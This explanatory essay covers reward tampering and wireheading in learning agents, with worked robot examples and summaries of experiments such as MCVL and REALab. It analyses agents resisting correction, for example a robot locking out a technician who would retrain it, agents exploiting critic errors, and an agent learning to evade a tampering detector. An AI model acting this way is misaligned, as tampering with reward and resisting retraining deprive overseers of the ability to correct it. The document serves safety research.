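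An agent like that seems possible, and blocking gives some reason to expect one, since the agent would usually learn to credit the button for reward before it knew about the wire. The button would keep all of that credit only while pressing it reliably brought reward. If a loose connection sometimes made the button fail, and the agent could tell when, the current in the wire would become the better predictor of reward.

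## Exploiting the critic's errors and shielding it from change

Suppose the credit stays on the trash, so the robot scores every plan to tamper with its reward below cleaning. The robot leaves its reward alone, as the argument from current values implies, but two things can still go wrong. A search for the highest score tends to find plans that the critic overrates. A robot that judges the future by its present critic may also have a reason to stop people from changing that critic.

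### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares several equally good plans. The critic's score for each is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each score is right on average. But the planner acts on the highest score, which belongs to the plan with the most favourable error because the true values are equal. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

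The second column of the table shows how much the critic overrates the winning plan on average. The other columns apply this to the robot. Its critic correctly scores cleaning at 10, but the robot also considers plans unlike anything in its training. Those plans are all worth 0, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5.

| Plans compared | Average overrating, errors of 1 | Average top score among worthless plans, errors of 5 | Chance that a worthless plan beats cleaning |
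|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 16.2 | over 99.9% |

With the same critic, the robot usually keeps cleaning when it considers ten strange plans but usually abandons the trash when it considers a hundred.

More search can still help when the critic makes errors. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-scored of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 above average, and its true value is about 2.3 above average. Search is most dangerous when the errors are much larger than the real differences between plans, which is likely for plans far from the training data.

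Q-learning has a similar problem during training, because each update uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed this in 1993. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the value that the update passes back is too high on average by

γε(m − 1) / (m + 1)

For a robot with five actions, errors of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to 0.6. Later updates build on the inflated values. If errors of the same size recur at every step, the excess grows until it reaches 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, and cleaning looks worth 16 instead of 10. (In one run among the experiments in the next section, the predicted return exceeded anything the agent could achieve.)

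Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, published in 2010, reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates that learn from different experience. The algorithm chooses the best-looking action using one set and takes that action's value from the other, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't inflate the update, though the resulting values can be too low. A planner could similarly check its chosen plan with a second critic. This would help only if the two critics made different mistakes, and two critics trained on cleaning might misjudge an unfamiliar plan in the same way.

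### How this differs from tampering

Suppose the critic mistakenly gives 20 for standing in a corner two steps from the trash, where the robot would earn nothing. Going there scores 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, so the robot goes. Each step in the corner brings no reward and changes the estimate to

V + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9V − V) = 0.99V

If the robot plans two steps ahead, staying in the corner scores 0.81V, where V is the learned value estimate, and walking back to the trash scores 0.81 × 10. After 69 steps V falls below 10, and the robot walks back. Further learning corrects an overrated plan in this way, but it reinforces tampering, because each press of the button would have brought real reward and raised the estimate.

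Exploiting the critic's errors can still lead to wireheading. A robot that follows overrated plans is exploring, and the critic might overrate the corner with the button. The chance of reaching and pressing the button through random actions alone was 1 in 125 million, but here the planner takes the robot to the button, and only the press has to happen by chance. If the robot has a 1 in 500 chance of taking each wrong action on any step, it has about a 13% chance of pressing the button for the first time during 69 steps beside it.

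Freezing the critic, one of the remedies for convergence, would prevent the robot from ever learning to value the button. It would also make this mistake permanent, so the robot would keep standing in the corner.

### Turner's claim that agents need not fool themselves

Turner addressed this problem in three posts in 2022. He uses the term "grader" for whatever scores an agent's plans, and he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence. He therefore rejects designs in which an agent considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest grade. He also rejects designs in which the agent's goal is to get a high grade.

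He gives the example of a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, or about actually working hard. At first, both versions of the boy study. But as the first gets smarter, he looks for flaws in his mother's judgement, because a plan that fools her satisfies him completely. The second has no reason to look for such a plan, because it wouldn't involve any hard work.

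In the third post, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner applies this to an AI that values making diamonds, arguing that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". The AI chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects from them, and it can choose what to think about next. It could look for plans that trick its own judgement or for a better way to synthesise diamonds. It predicts that the first search would produce few diamonds, so it carries out the second.

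He doesn't claim that such an agent avoids all errors of this kind. If he were in a bad mood while considering one of three research projects, he might wrongly reject it, but he wouldn't expect the mistake to kill him. He distinguishes such accidents from a deliberate search for the largest possible error.

This is a plausible account of how a thoughtful person plans, but it requires an agent that can predict where its own judgement is unreliable. The robot with MuZero's design cannot do this. MuZero's search directs more simulations to actions that have scored well so far. Averaging the scores from those simulations reduces the effect of one wild estimate, but the search does not check whether a high score is believable.

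### Objections to the claim

Turner's third post includes preliminary code for a planner of the kind he wants. It starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five modifications at a time. It adopts the first one that its diamond evaluator scores above the current plan, then repeats until it finds no improvement. Rohin Shah objected that this loop seems to exist only to find plans that the evaluator scores highly, which is what Turner had warned against.

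Turner replied that a planner is more than a loop and an evaluator, because training also shapes the plans it generates. An agent that earned reward by making diamonds would tend to propose plans about diamonds. An agent rewarded for high grades would have learned tricks for getting them, and might propose studying the grader. He conceded that he had no satisfactory general definition of the difference between the two agents.

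Shah answered that if the difference lies in what past rewards reinforced, anyone arguing that one design is safe has to explain how training would produce the right reinforcement history. That seems correct. Turner's diamond-making AI starts with the value its designers intended, just as the argument from current values starts with a critic that scores tampering below the task.

Another exchange concerned an agent much like MuZero, with a value network, a network that proposes actions, a world model and a tree search. One commenter argued that the search, the world model and the action network together look for situations that the value network scores abnormally high. The agent can do this without inspecting its own code or intending to fool itself.

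The reply compared the action network to a program that generates pictures of faces. If someone generates 10,000 pictures and keeps the five that a face classifier scores highest, those five will probably still be faces. Some meaningless patterns would score even higher, but the generator hardly ever produces them.

MuZero's policy network protects the robot in a similar way. If the network proposes only variations on cleaning, where the critic's errors have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1, the best-scored of 1,000 plans is overrated by only about 0.3. The robot is protected because it doesn't consider other plans, and the protection weakens if it searches more widely or moves to a building where the familiar plans no longer work.

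The commenter also pointed out that the action network can learn the critic's mistakes. If a critic overrates blue diamonds, training will push the action network towards obtaining blue ones. An agent that finds a bucket of blue paint may then start painting diamonds, even though it never saw paint in training. A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent would have learned to respond to the things that led to reward in training, which didn't include paint. Whether the action network generalises to paint is the same sort of question as whether the critic generalises to the button. Neither commenter had an experiment to settle it.

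Turner has an imagined Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, object that becoming smarter means considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become smarter in a way that led it to deceive itself, if it could foresee this. The imagined Soares replies that the AI must then solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner agrees, and expects the AI to manage it because it has advantages that human designers lack.

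Byrnes objected that the conflict doesn't disappear when an agent values diamonds directly, because the agent values diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from the designers'. If the robot counted pieces of trash, it might shred one newspaper into a thousand pieces and put them away one by one. The designers would call this an exploit, but the plan would be excellent by the robot's own values, and it would find no mistake however long it reflected on them. Turner later attributed much of his disagreement with Byrnes to unclear writing, and clarified that he objects to agents whose main or only aim is a high grade, not to every agent that grades its plans.

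### Why an agent might protect its critic

An agent that can foresee changes in its own judgement may also try to prevent them. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent in which a learning rule, separate from the planner, edits the planner's desires after each reward. If the planner learns enough about itself, it may discover this rule. Byrnes expects that by default it would then sabotage the rule as soon as it could, to keep its current goals.

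Suppose a technician will arrive in two time steps to retrain the robot to sort laundry. The robot can go on cleaning until then, or spend both steps locking the door and clean undisturbed afterwards. The table compares a robot that predicts how updates will change its behaviour with one that doesn't. Both use their present critics for every score and predict no reward for pressing the button. As in Turner's argument, the first robot expects that pressing the button would lead it to stop cleaning.

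| Plan | Robot that foresees its updates | Robot that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with no technician coming | 10 | 10 |
| Walk to the button and press it once | 0 | 5.9 |
| Clean until the technician arrives | 1.9 | 10 |
| Lock the door, then clean | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The robot that foresees its updates rejects the button because pressing it would lead the robot to stop putting trash away. It locks the technician out for the same reason. The other robot lets the technician in because it scores the future as if it will still be cleaning after the visit.

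Premise 4, that the agent uses its present critic to score everything that happens after a change, doesn't by itself make an agent resist correction. The agent resists when it can also predict its own behaviour after the change, an ability that Turner's stronger claim about wireheading also requires. The theorem about realistic agents that rewrite themselves similarly links resistance to wireheading with resistance to correction. Designers who rely on this foresight to keep an agent away from the button can't assume it will play no part when they try to retrain the agent.

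This also explains Pope's remark that an AI might want control of its reward button to protect its values. Seizing the button would look like the first step in wireheading, since an agent that wants reward also has a reason to do it. Observers could tell the two agents apart only afterwards, when the one that wanted reward pressed the button and the one protecting its values kept everyone away from it. By then, either agent's trainers would have lost the means to correct it.

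Shielding the critic also preserves its errors. Suppose the robot that overrates the corner can foresee that a few dozen steps without reward will lower its estimate of the corner's value and lead it to resume cleaning. Its current critic assigns 20 to the corner and 10 to cleaning, so the robot would evaluate this correction as a loss. If it could switch off its learning rule, it would have a reason to do so and stay in the corner.

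An agent might accept such a correction if it regarded its critic as a fallible estimate. Vivek Hebbar suggested a framework of this kind in a comment that Turner discusses. The agent is loyal to an ideal utility function, which its critic only approximates. Using the critic, the agent can recognise that an unrestricted search for high scores would probably find the critic's mistakes, and it would willingly replace the critic with a better approximation. Turner doubts that people have an ideal utility function behind their ordinary values.

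A learned critic approximates the return the agent would actually receive. The actual return from going to the button is 81, so a robot that deferred to the actual return would leave the corner and, once it had learned about the button, go and press it.

### Whether an agent could come to welcome correction

Byrnes thinks outcomes other than sabotage are possible, because people can be indifferent to some edits to their preferences and strongly opposed to others. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if his taste changed, but he would mind very much if some process in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He suggests that an agent could even want the editing to continue. This would be part of corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

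In the robot's case, the critic would have to assign value to the technician finishing the job. Leaving the door open scores 1.9 and locking it scores 8.1, so the robot would let the technician in if that value added more than 6.2 to the score for leaving the door open. The robot would still predict that the trash would stay on the floor, but the critic would give more weight to the correction.

Byrnes describes two ways to produce such a desire. One is to use a reward function that is exactly right, which might lead the learning rule to attach high value to its own continued operation. He suspects that designers would need tools for reading the agent's thoughts to deliver rewards that precisely. The other is to use such tools to find the concept of undisturbed editing in the agent's world model and set its value by hand. He considers it less promising to keep the agent from learning about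 the demon or to guard the demon with computer security.

He also proposes dividing the critic into two layers. The learning rule would train dozens of separate predictions about each plan, and a short, readable function would combine them into a score. He thinks brains do something like this with hunger. One part predicts whether a plan will lead to food, and another gives that prediction more weight when the body needs energy. The designers of the cleaning robot could give a positive weight to "trash will go into the can" and a weight of 0 to "the number in the reward memory will rise". A supervisor could change the weights at once, without waiting for the robot to learn from new rewards.

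Byrnes presents this as a promising direction, not a worked-out plan. The approach makes the robot's values easier to read and change, but a robot that foresaw a change to its weights would still judge that change by its current weights. It would need another reason to leave the supervisor's controls alone.

A robot that wants to be corrected also has to distinguish between corrections. Pressing the button also leads to the critic being edited, so a robot that welcomed every edit would lose Turner's reason for refusing to press it. It would have to welcome the technician's changes and reject those that come from tampering. If every edit in training came from rewards that the designers intended, the robot could learn to value either editing in general or correction by its designers, because its experience would fit both equally well, as it did with the trash and the number in the reward memory.

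## Experiments with agents that screen updates by their current value estimates

An agent could screen updates by first trying each one on a copy of itself. Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski built agents that do this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When a reward surprises the agent, it predicts how it would behave after learning from the experience and scores that behaviour with its current reward model and critic. If the score is lower than it would be without the experience, the agent discards the experience.

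The idea of judging changes by present goals comes from the theory of current-utility agents. These experiments apply it to ordinary neural networks that learn from reward, so they test the argument from current values more closely than the theorems do.

### How the agent tries out an experience

The method, MCVL for short, extends a standard learner that stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Before storing a new experience, the agent makes two copies of its networks. Both copies train for the same number of steps on the stored experiences, but only the second also trains on the new one.

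The agent then runs each copy's policy in a simulation, from the same starting states, and scores each run as

score = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model, Q is the critic and n is the number of steps in the run. MuZero scores imagined plans with almost the same formula. Both networks keep their present weights throughout the scoring. The agent averages over several runs and keeps the new experience only if the second copy's average is at least as high as the first's. If it discards the experience, it also goes back to the start of the task.

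Suppose the cleaning robot uses this method and presses the button by accident. Its reward model predicts 0 for a press, and its critic gives 8.1 for standing beside the button. The first copy keeps cleaning and scores 10. The second learns to walk to the button and keep pressing it. Over a run of 30 steps, the frozen reward model gives the second copy 0 and the critic adds 0.9³⁰ × 8.1, or about 0.3. The second copy scores lower, so the robot discards the press. Its networks never train on the press's reward of 10, so the critic does not start to converge on the value of pressing.

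To save time, the agent runs the check only when a reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set amount. If the robot's reward model had learned to predict the number in the reward memory, it would correctly predict 10 for a press, and the experience would go into the store unchecked. A full check would probably have let the experience through as well, since such a reward model scores pressing above cleaning.

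The check would also stop a technician from retraining the robot to sort laundry. A copy trained on rewards for laundry would leave the trash on the floor, so the robot's current networks would give that copy a low score. The designers could switch the check off, because it is part of their code rather than the robot's choice, but they would have to do so each time they wanted to change the robot's goal.

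### What the guarantee assumes

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the check works if the scores are accurate enough. Suppose each copy's policy is scored to within ε of its true return, meaning its return under the reward the designers intended. The agent then always discards an experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never discards one that would raise it by 2ε or more.

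The margin is 2ε because the two scores can be wrong in opposite directions. If ε is 1, a policy worth 10 scores at least 9 and a policy worth 7.5 scores at most 8.5, so the agent always tells them apart. But a policy worth 8.5 might score 9.5 and be accepted. The limit applies to each experience separately, so an agent that kept many slightly harmful experiences could lose more than 2ε in total.

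If the simulation is accurate, the size of ε depends on the two networks:

ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error in any situation and ε_Q is the critic's. The grid world experiments used γ = 0.95 and runs of 30 steps, which gives 15.7 × ε_R + 0.21 × ε_Q.

The networks' largest errors may well be on tampering, which the agent has never tried. If the robot's reward model predicts 10 for a press when the intended reward is 0, ε_R is at least 10. With the robot's discount factor and 30-step runs, the formula gives a margin of more than 190, although cleaning is worth only 10. The guarantee therefore can't support premise 3, that the critic scores tampering below the task. It is useful only if the networks already give tampering about as low a value as the designers would.

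### Seven tasks with a flaw in the reward

The researchers tested MCVL in four grid worlds and in three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task had an unintended source of reward.

| Task | What the agent should do | Unintended source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upwards | A cell pays 5 when the agent steps on it |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell carries no penalty when the supervisor is away |
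| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to a goal area | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in a hidden region for 15 steps pays 50, once |
| Ant | Walk forwards on four legs | Hitting the ground hard at speed triggers a large bonus |
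| HalfCheetah | Run forwards on two legs | Running fast with the front of the body low triggers a bonus |

Only some of these are reward tampering. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent changes the reward function, and in Tomato Watering, it falsifies its own observations. In Absent Supervisor, it exploits a gap in supervision, which is gaming rather than tampering. Opryshko and colleagues call all of them reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking.

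MCVL needs some initial experience without the exploit, or its networks can't distinguish progress on the task from the unintended reward. In the grid worlds, random moves soon find the exploit, so the researchers first trained the agents in a version that lacked it. For the MuJoCo tasks, they collected the initial experience from random movements in the full version, since these rarely trigger the unintended reward.

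The standard learners were DDQN in the grid worlds and TD3 in MuJoCo. DDQN combines van Hasselt's double Q-learning with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for some random moves. TD3 trains a policy network to choose movements that its critic rates highly. The researchers ran each learner with and without MCVL. They also trained an "oracle" on the intended reward and included a frozen policy that stopped learning after the initial phase. All started from the same pretrained networks, and the researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

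### Two of the grid worlds in detail

In Box Moving, the agent moves up or down a corridor. Some cells contain arrows, and stepping on an arrow moves the box in the arrow's direction. The box returns to the centre when it reaches the top, so the agent can raise it indefinitely by alternating between two up-arrows. In the full version, a cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5. To collect this repeatedly, the agent has to keep lowering the box by stepping on down-arrows.

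The safe version doesn't give this reward of 5, so the reward model doesn't predict it, and the first one triggers the check. Each copy trains for 500 steps. The copy that trains on the reward learns to go back for more, lowering the box in the process. The frozen reward model doesn't count the extra reward, so this copy scores below the one that keeps to the up-arrows, and the agent discards the experience.

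A third version tests whether MCVL just blocks unfamiliar rewards. Here the agent can collect the reward of 5 and still push the box up, so the copy that learns about this reward scores no worse than the other copy. The agent discarded no experiences and learned the same policy as the oracle.

Rocks and Diamonds is an environment from Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering, with the rewards changed. Each diamond in the goal area gives a reward of 1 per step and each rock gives −1. After the agent steps on the switch, each rock gives 10 instead. Stepping on the switch needn't trigger the check, because the surprising reward comes only when a rock in the goal area gives 10. The copy that learns from this reward brings more rocks. The frozen reward model learned that rocks are bad, so it scores this copy below the one that brings diamonds.

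At first, the simulated runs used for scoring started from wherever the agent was. But the agent can't get a rock back out of the goal area, so after one had gone in, the comparison gave the same result every time. Starting the runs from the beginning of the task solved this.

### Why the ordinary learners exploited the reward

Without MCVL, DDQN and TD3 learned to exploit the unintended rewards at the expense of the intended task. With MCVL, their final performance was close to the oracle's on all seven tasks. The frozen policy did much worse than the oracle in MuJoCo, so an agent could not do well there without learning anything new.

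DDQN's failure is particularly relevant to the argument from current values. The agent usually takes the action that its current critic rates highest, as premise 1 requires. It doesn't predict its future critics, so it can't count their ratings in an action's favour, which satisfies premise 4. Premise 2 was also true after pretraining in the safe version, because the agent had never received the unintended reward. It still ended up exploiting that reward, because random moves led the agent to it and the critic then learned from it.

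Less random exploration would not always have prevented this. In Reacher, TD3 found the bonus when the target happened to be inside the hidden region. The arm held still there because that was its task, and after 15 steps it received the bonus of 50. Similarly, a cleaning robot could press its button while picking up trash that had landed on the button.

### Looking only one step ahead

MCVL's copies train for hundreds or thousands of steps before the agent compares them. The researchers also tried a version that used less compute, comparing the agent's policy just before and after a single training step. It did not reliably prevent the exploit, because one step hardly ever changes what the agent does, and by the time its behaviour changes, both the critic and the reward model already favour the exploit.

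The earlier example of the robot and its button shows why the comparison may never find a loss. A robot that relied on its critic alone first preferred to walk to the button after 14 presses. The first 13 updates leave its behaviour unchanged, so the policies before and after each update get the same score, and the robot keeps those experiences. The fourteenth update changes the policy. By then the reward model has trained on 13 presses and may well predict close to 10 for the next, so a long run of pressing scores far above cleaning.

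Training the copies for longer solves this because it shows where an experience leads while the networks that judge it still have their old values. When the copies trained for less time in Box Moving, the agent missed some of the harmful experiences and still learned the exploit, though more slowly.

### How much clean experience the agent needs

Without pretraining in the safe version of Box Moving, MCVL did no better than ordinary DDQN. Some seeds avoided the exploit after 100 steps of pretraining, and all of them did after 300, even though most had not yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

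This is encouraging given Byrnes's dilemma about how far reward should change the critic. MCVL's networks only have to rank two policies correctly, and in this small task they could do that long before they had mastered the task itself. The agent could then keep learning from experiences that passed the check.

The clean experience must also resemble what the agent encounters later. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only how the grid looked, but the agent then detected harmful experiences less consistently. Its reward predictions were badly wrong in the unfamiliar scene. Removing two walls after pretraining, which opened a shorter safe route, also made the check less reliable.

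Simpler rules for handling suspicious rewards did worse in Box Moving. An agent that discarded every surprising reward avoided training on the exploit but also lost useful information and never reached the best policy. Replacing the reward with a punishment was less effective than discarding the experience, because the punished experiences stayed in the store. The copies therefore also learned to avoid the exploit, and the agent could no longer predict what a new experience of the exploit would lead to.

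In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies reward hacking in language models, penalties reduced the hacking while letting performance on the real task keep improving, and did so better than some other remedies. Penalties may have worked better there than with MCVL because a separate test identified the hacking. MCVL has to detect hacking by forecasting, and penalties interfere with the forecast.

### When the observations are false

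MCVL prevented the exploit in Tomato Watering only when the researchers gave it a world model that still tracked which tomatoes had water after the bucket made dry ones look watered.

Without such a model, the simulated runs would contain the same false observations as the real ones. A copy that went to the bucket would appear to have watered every tomato, so even a reward model that had correctly learned to reward watered tomatoes would give it a high score. The cleaning robot had the same problem with the video of trash.

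Hibbard's answer was a model-based utility function, which depends on an accurate model of the world. In Tomato Watering, the researchers supplied the accurate state themselves, so the experiment supports the idea that an accurate world model would help, but it doesn't show how an agent could learn one.

### Freezing the reward model instead

Some of MCVL's success may come simply from a reward model that learned from clean experience. To test this, the researchers removed the check and froze the reward model after pretraining. The policy and critic still learned from every experience, but they used the frozen model's predictions instead of the rewards the agent received. The resulting agent resembles one that optimises its current reward function. Freezing the reward model is also a version of early stopping, the remedy that Byrnes considers too crude.

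The agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In those five, it could keep improving without MCVL's comparisons, as long as new rewards didn't change what it treated as rewarding.

The frozen version failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten seeds did worse than the worst oracle run. The reward the agent received was also low, which suggests that the frozen model had misjudged the task. The frozen version also failed in Tomato Watering, but the comparison there is unfair because MCVL's check used the undeceived world model, and the frozen version had no such check.

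One of the ten Ant runs shows the optimizer's curse. The policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model until its predicted return was far above anything an ant could achieve, while its real performance collapsed. This happened because the policy trained for a long time against fixed predictions, some of which were much too high, and not because new rewards had corrupted the model.

The reward model also mattered more than the critic in some of MCVL's own scores. The critic's estimate had a weight of 0.21 in the grid worlds and 0.61 in Reacher, where γ was 0.99 and runs lasted 50 steps. In Ant and HalfCheetah, runs of up to 1,000 steps reduced the weight to about 0.00004, so the critic contributed practically nothing to the comparison, although it still guided TD3's behaviour.

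In preliminary tests with much shorter runs, an agent doing the real task sometimes had to cross several low-reward states before it reached a good one, so a copy that stayed at the exploit scored higher. An accurate critic would have corrected for this by estimating the reward available after the run ended. The results are therefore better evidence that a reward model can learn a preference for the task from clean experience than that a critic can.

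### From screening updates to choosing plans

MCVL screens what the agent learns from, but the agent chooses actions in the same way as DDQN or TD3. No agent in these experiments considered a plan to tamper and rejected it.

The scoring provides some indirect evidence about planners. MCVL simulates a copy of the agent that has learned the exploit, and the copy produces a sequence of actions that leads to the unintended reward. MCVL then scores this sequence with networks that have never trained on that reward. A planner with the same networks and simulator would give the sequence the same score. So in the tasks where the check worked, premise 3 seems to have been true when the agent first encountered the exploit.

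MCVL compares two policies trained on nearly the same data, so many of the errors in their scores cancel out. But a planner would face a harder test, because it might compare thousands of sequences and choose the one with the highest score. The ant that exploited its reward model's errors suggests what can happen when an agent searches more extensively.

The tasks also gave the networks little opportunity to learn the wrong rule. The networks received an encoding of the grid in the grid worlds, and the arm's joint angles and speeds and the target's position in Reacher. These inputs did not include the contents of a reward memory, so the networks could not have learned to attribute reward to it during clean training.

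Most of the scoring used the true dynamics of the task, so the agent could run its copies in a perfect simulator. The researchers tried a learned world model only in Box Moving, where it worked equally well. They trained that model on 50 episodes of random moves, which would be far too few for a building with people and trash in it.

Trying out experiences also takes a lot of computation. In Box Moving, one check takes 1,000 training updates across the two copies, which equals the number of steps in the main phase of training. This is practical only if surprises are rare. In MuJoCo, MCVL took 1.8 times as long as TD3 on Reacher, 3 times as long on Ant and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah.

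The experiments also rely on simulation to return the agent to the start after each rejection, whereas a real robot would still be beside the button. The researchers added this reset because the agent sometimes failed to recognise a second harmful experience in the same episode. The first one was missing from the store, so the copies had no connected path from the start to the exploit and couldn't learn to go there.

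A more common safeguard penalises an agent for straying from a policy known to be safe. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any strength of penalty would rank the oracle's policy above both the frozen policy and the exploiting one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength did so for any seed. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvements, because the best policy was also far from the safe one. They compared existing policies and did not train agents under the penalty, but the result shows why judging each change by its consequences is appealing.

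### Agents that can tamper from the start

Other experiments skip the clean training and give agents the means to tamper from the start. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) introduced a platform that stores each reward as the distance between two blocks in a simulated room, where the agent reads it. The agent can change the reading by pushing a block. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

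In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on this platform to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
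|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental collisions. An otherwise similar agent that read its reward from the blocks usually ignored the apples and carried the blocks around. These averages come from only two seeds per agent, and this agent's tampering differed by 20 percentage points between seeds.

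More recent experiments without clean training have similar results. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a deep Q-network could earn reward with an action called "cover" without delivering any dirt. It finished with a reward of 23 and delivered none. A version with a constraint against the exploit also earned 23, but dealt with two of the four pieces of dirt. Metoyer repeated the experiment on artificial needs in a second grid world. None of 20 runs solved the task when the agent could reset its needs, but all 20 did when it couldn't. Premise 2 worked against all of these agents from early in training, much as it did against MCVL without pretraining.

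The approval agents in REALab are more relevant to the argument from current values. Instead of a reward, they received a rating of each action that already accounted for its long-term consequences, so they only had to maximise the present rating. The ratings came from a critic trained with secure rewards. The argument relies on this kind of critic, but here the critic was outside the agent, and its ratings reached the agent through the blocks.

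These agents mostly collected apples. They had no reason to cross the room to tamper later, but they moved a block if their route passed close to it. A critic with the right values did not prevent tampering when the agent could corrupt its output and then learn from the result.

Decoupled approval reduces this problem by having the agent choose which action to ask about separately from the action it takes. Suppose a robot cleans or presses its button with equal probability. The correct ratings are 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing, and a press adds 10 to whatever rating the robot reads on that step. If the robot asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing, and learns to press. If it chooses the question separately, each action's rating is inflated by 10 half the time. The average ratings are then 6 for cleaning and 5 for pressing, so the robot learns to clean.

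Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. It could fail if tampering raised the rating of some actions more than others, for example if the agent persuaded a human supervisor that pressing buttons was a good idea.

They also trained a network to recognise tampering and penalised the agent whenever the network detected it. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. The agent that trained against it eventually learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without the detector ending the episode.

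An agent with MCVL could get around the check in a similar way. If it tried many ways to tamper, it would discard those that lowered its score and learn from any that didn't. Each of the seven tasks contained only one planted exploit, so they give little indication of how often this would happen in a world with many exploits.

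## Evidence from animals and people

Drugs and electrodes can trigger the signals that animal and human brains learn from, without the food or company that normally triggers them. These brains also plan with learned values, so both sides of the dispute cite them as evidence. Byrnes points to his own lack of interest in cocaine, which he has never tried. Someone who expects a learned value function to come to rate tampering highly can point to people who tried cocaine and couldn't stop using it.

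### How closely a brain resembles the robot

The best match is between the TD error and dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to signal to others. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how an animal's dopamine neurons respond when a light or tone regularly comes before a drop of juice. At first, they fire when the juice arrives. After many pairings, they fire at the light or tone and respond less to the juice. A TD error would shift in the same way, because the animal now expects the juice but still can't predict when the light or tone will come.

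Blocking allows a stricter test. If one cue already predicts a reward, an animal doesn't learn to associate a second cue with it, so the animal has no reason to expect a reward after the second, "blocked" cue. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons fire if a reward follows a blocked cue but don't react if none does.

Dopamine therefore corresponds to δ in the robot's learning rule, not to the number in its reward memory. It doesn't correspond to pleasure either. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes experiments in which Berridge and Robinson judged rats' pleasure and disgust from their facial expressions. Altering the rats' dopamine changed how strongly rewards reinforced their behaviour but didn't change their expressions, while altering their opioid signals did. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting,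 the pull that a reward exerts, separately from enjoyment of it.

The critic's output is closer to wanting than to pleasure, but it matches wanting only loosely. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) treats wanting as depending on both past learning and the brain's present state. Someone who feels sick can lose interest in cake at once, without having to eat another slice and learn that it is now unpleasant. The robot's critic could adjust its value this way only if its input included something like nausea and its training had covered that signal.

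A rat may also press a lever out of habit, without planning. Suppose a rat has learned to press for cheese, and an experimenter then makes cheese repulsive by pairing it with a chemical that causes nausea. If the rat plans, it will stop pressing because it foresees the cheese, but if it acts from habit, it will carry on because the habit stores only the value of pressing. Redish reports that rats tend to plan after a little training and to act from habit after a lot, so a rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times may be more like a PPO policy than like the robot.

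### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which researchers put a wire into an animal's brain and let the animal switch on the current. Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that rats would work for this stimulation. Redish notes that animals will do so even when they must give up many other rewards. Some rats have pressed a lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink. People with electrodes in their brains also switched on the current, but the stimulation they sought most was not always the most pleasant.

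These results fit the convergence argument, since the animals had already received the stimulation and came to value whatever produced it. They don't show whether an agent would refuse the stimulation before experiencing it. A rat can't know what the lever does until it has pressed it, so before the first press it has no tampering plan to reject.

Electrical stimulation of the brain also differs from the robot's button. The critic eventually learns to expect the button's reward, but an electrode that releases dopamine seems to raise the TD error itself, whatever the animal expected.

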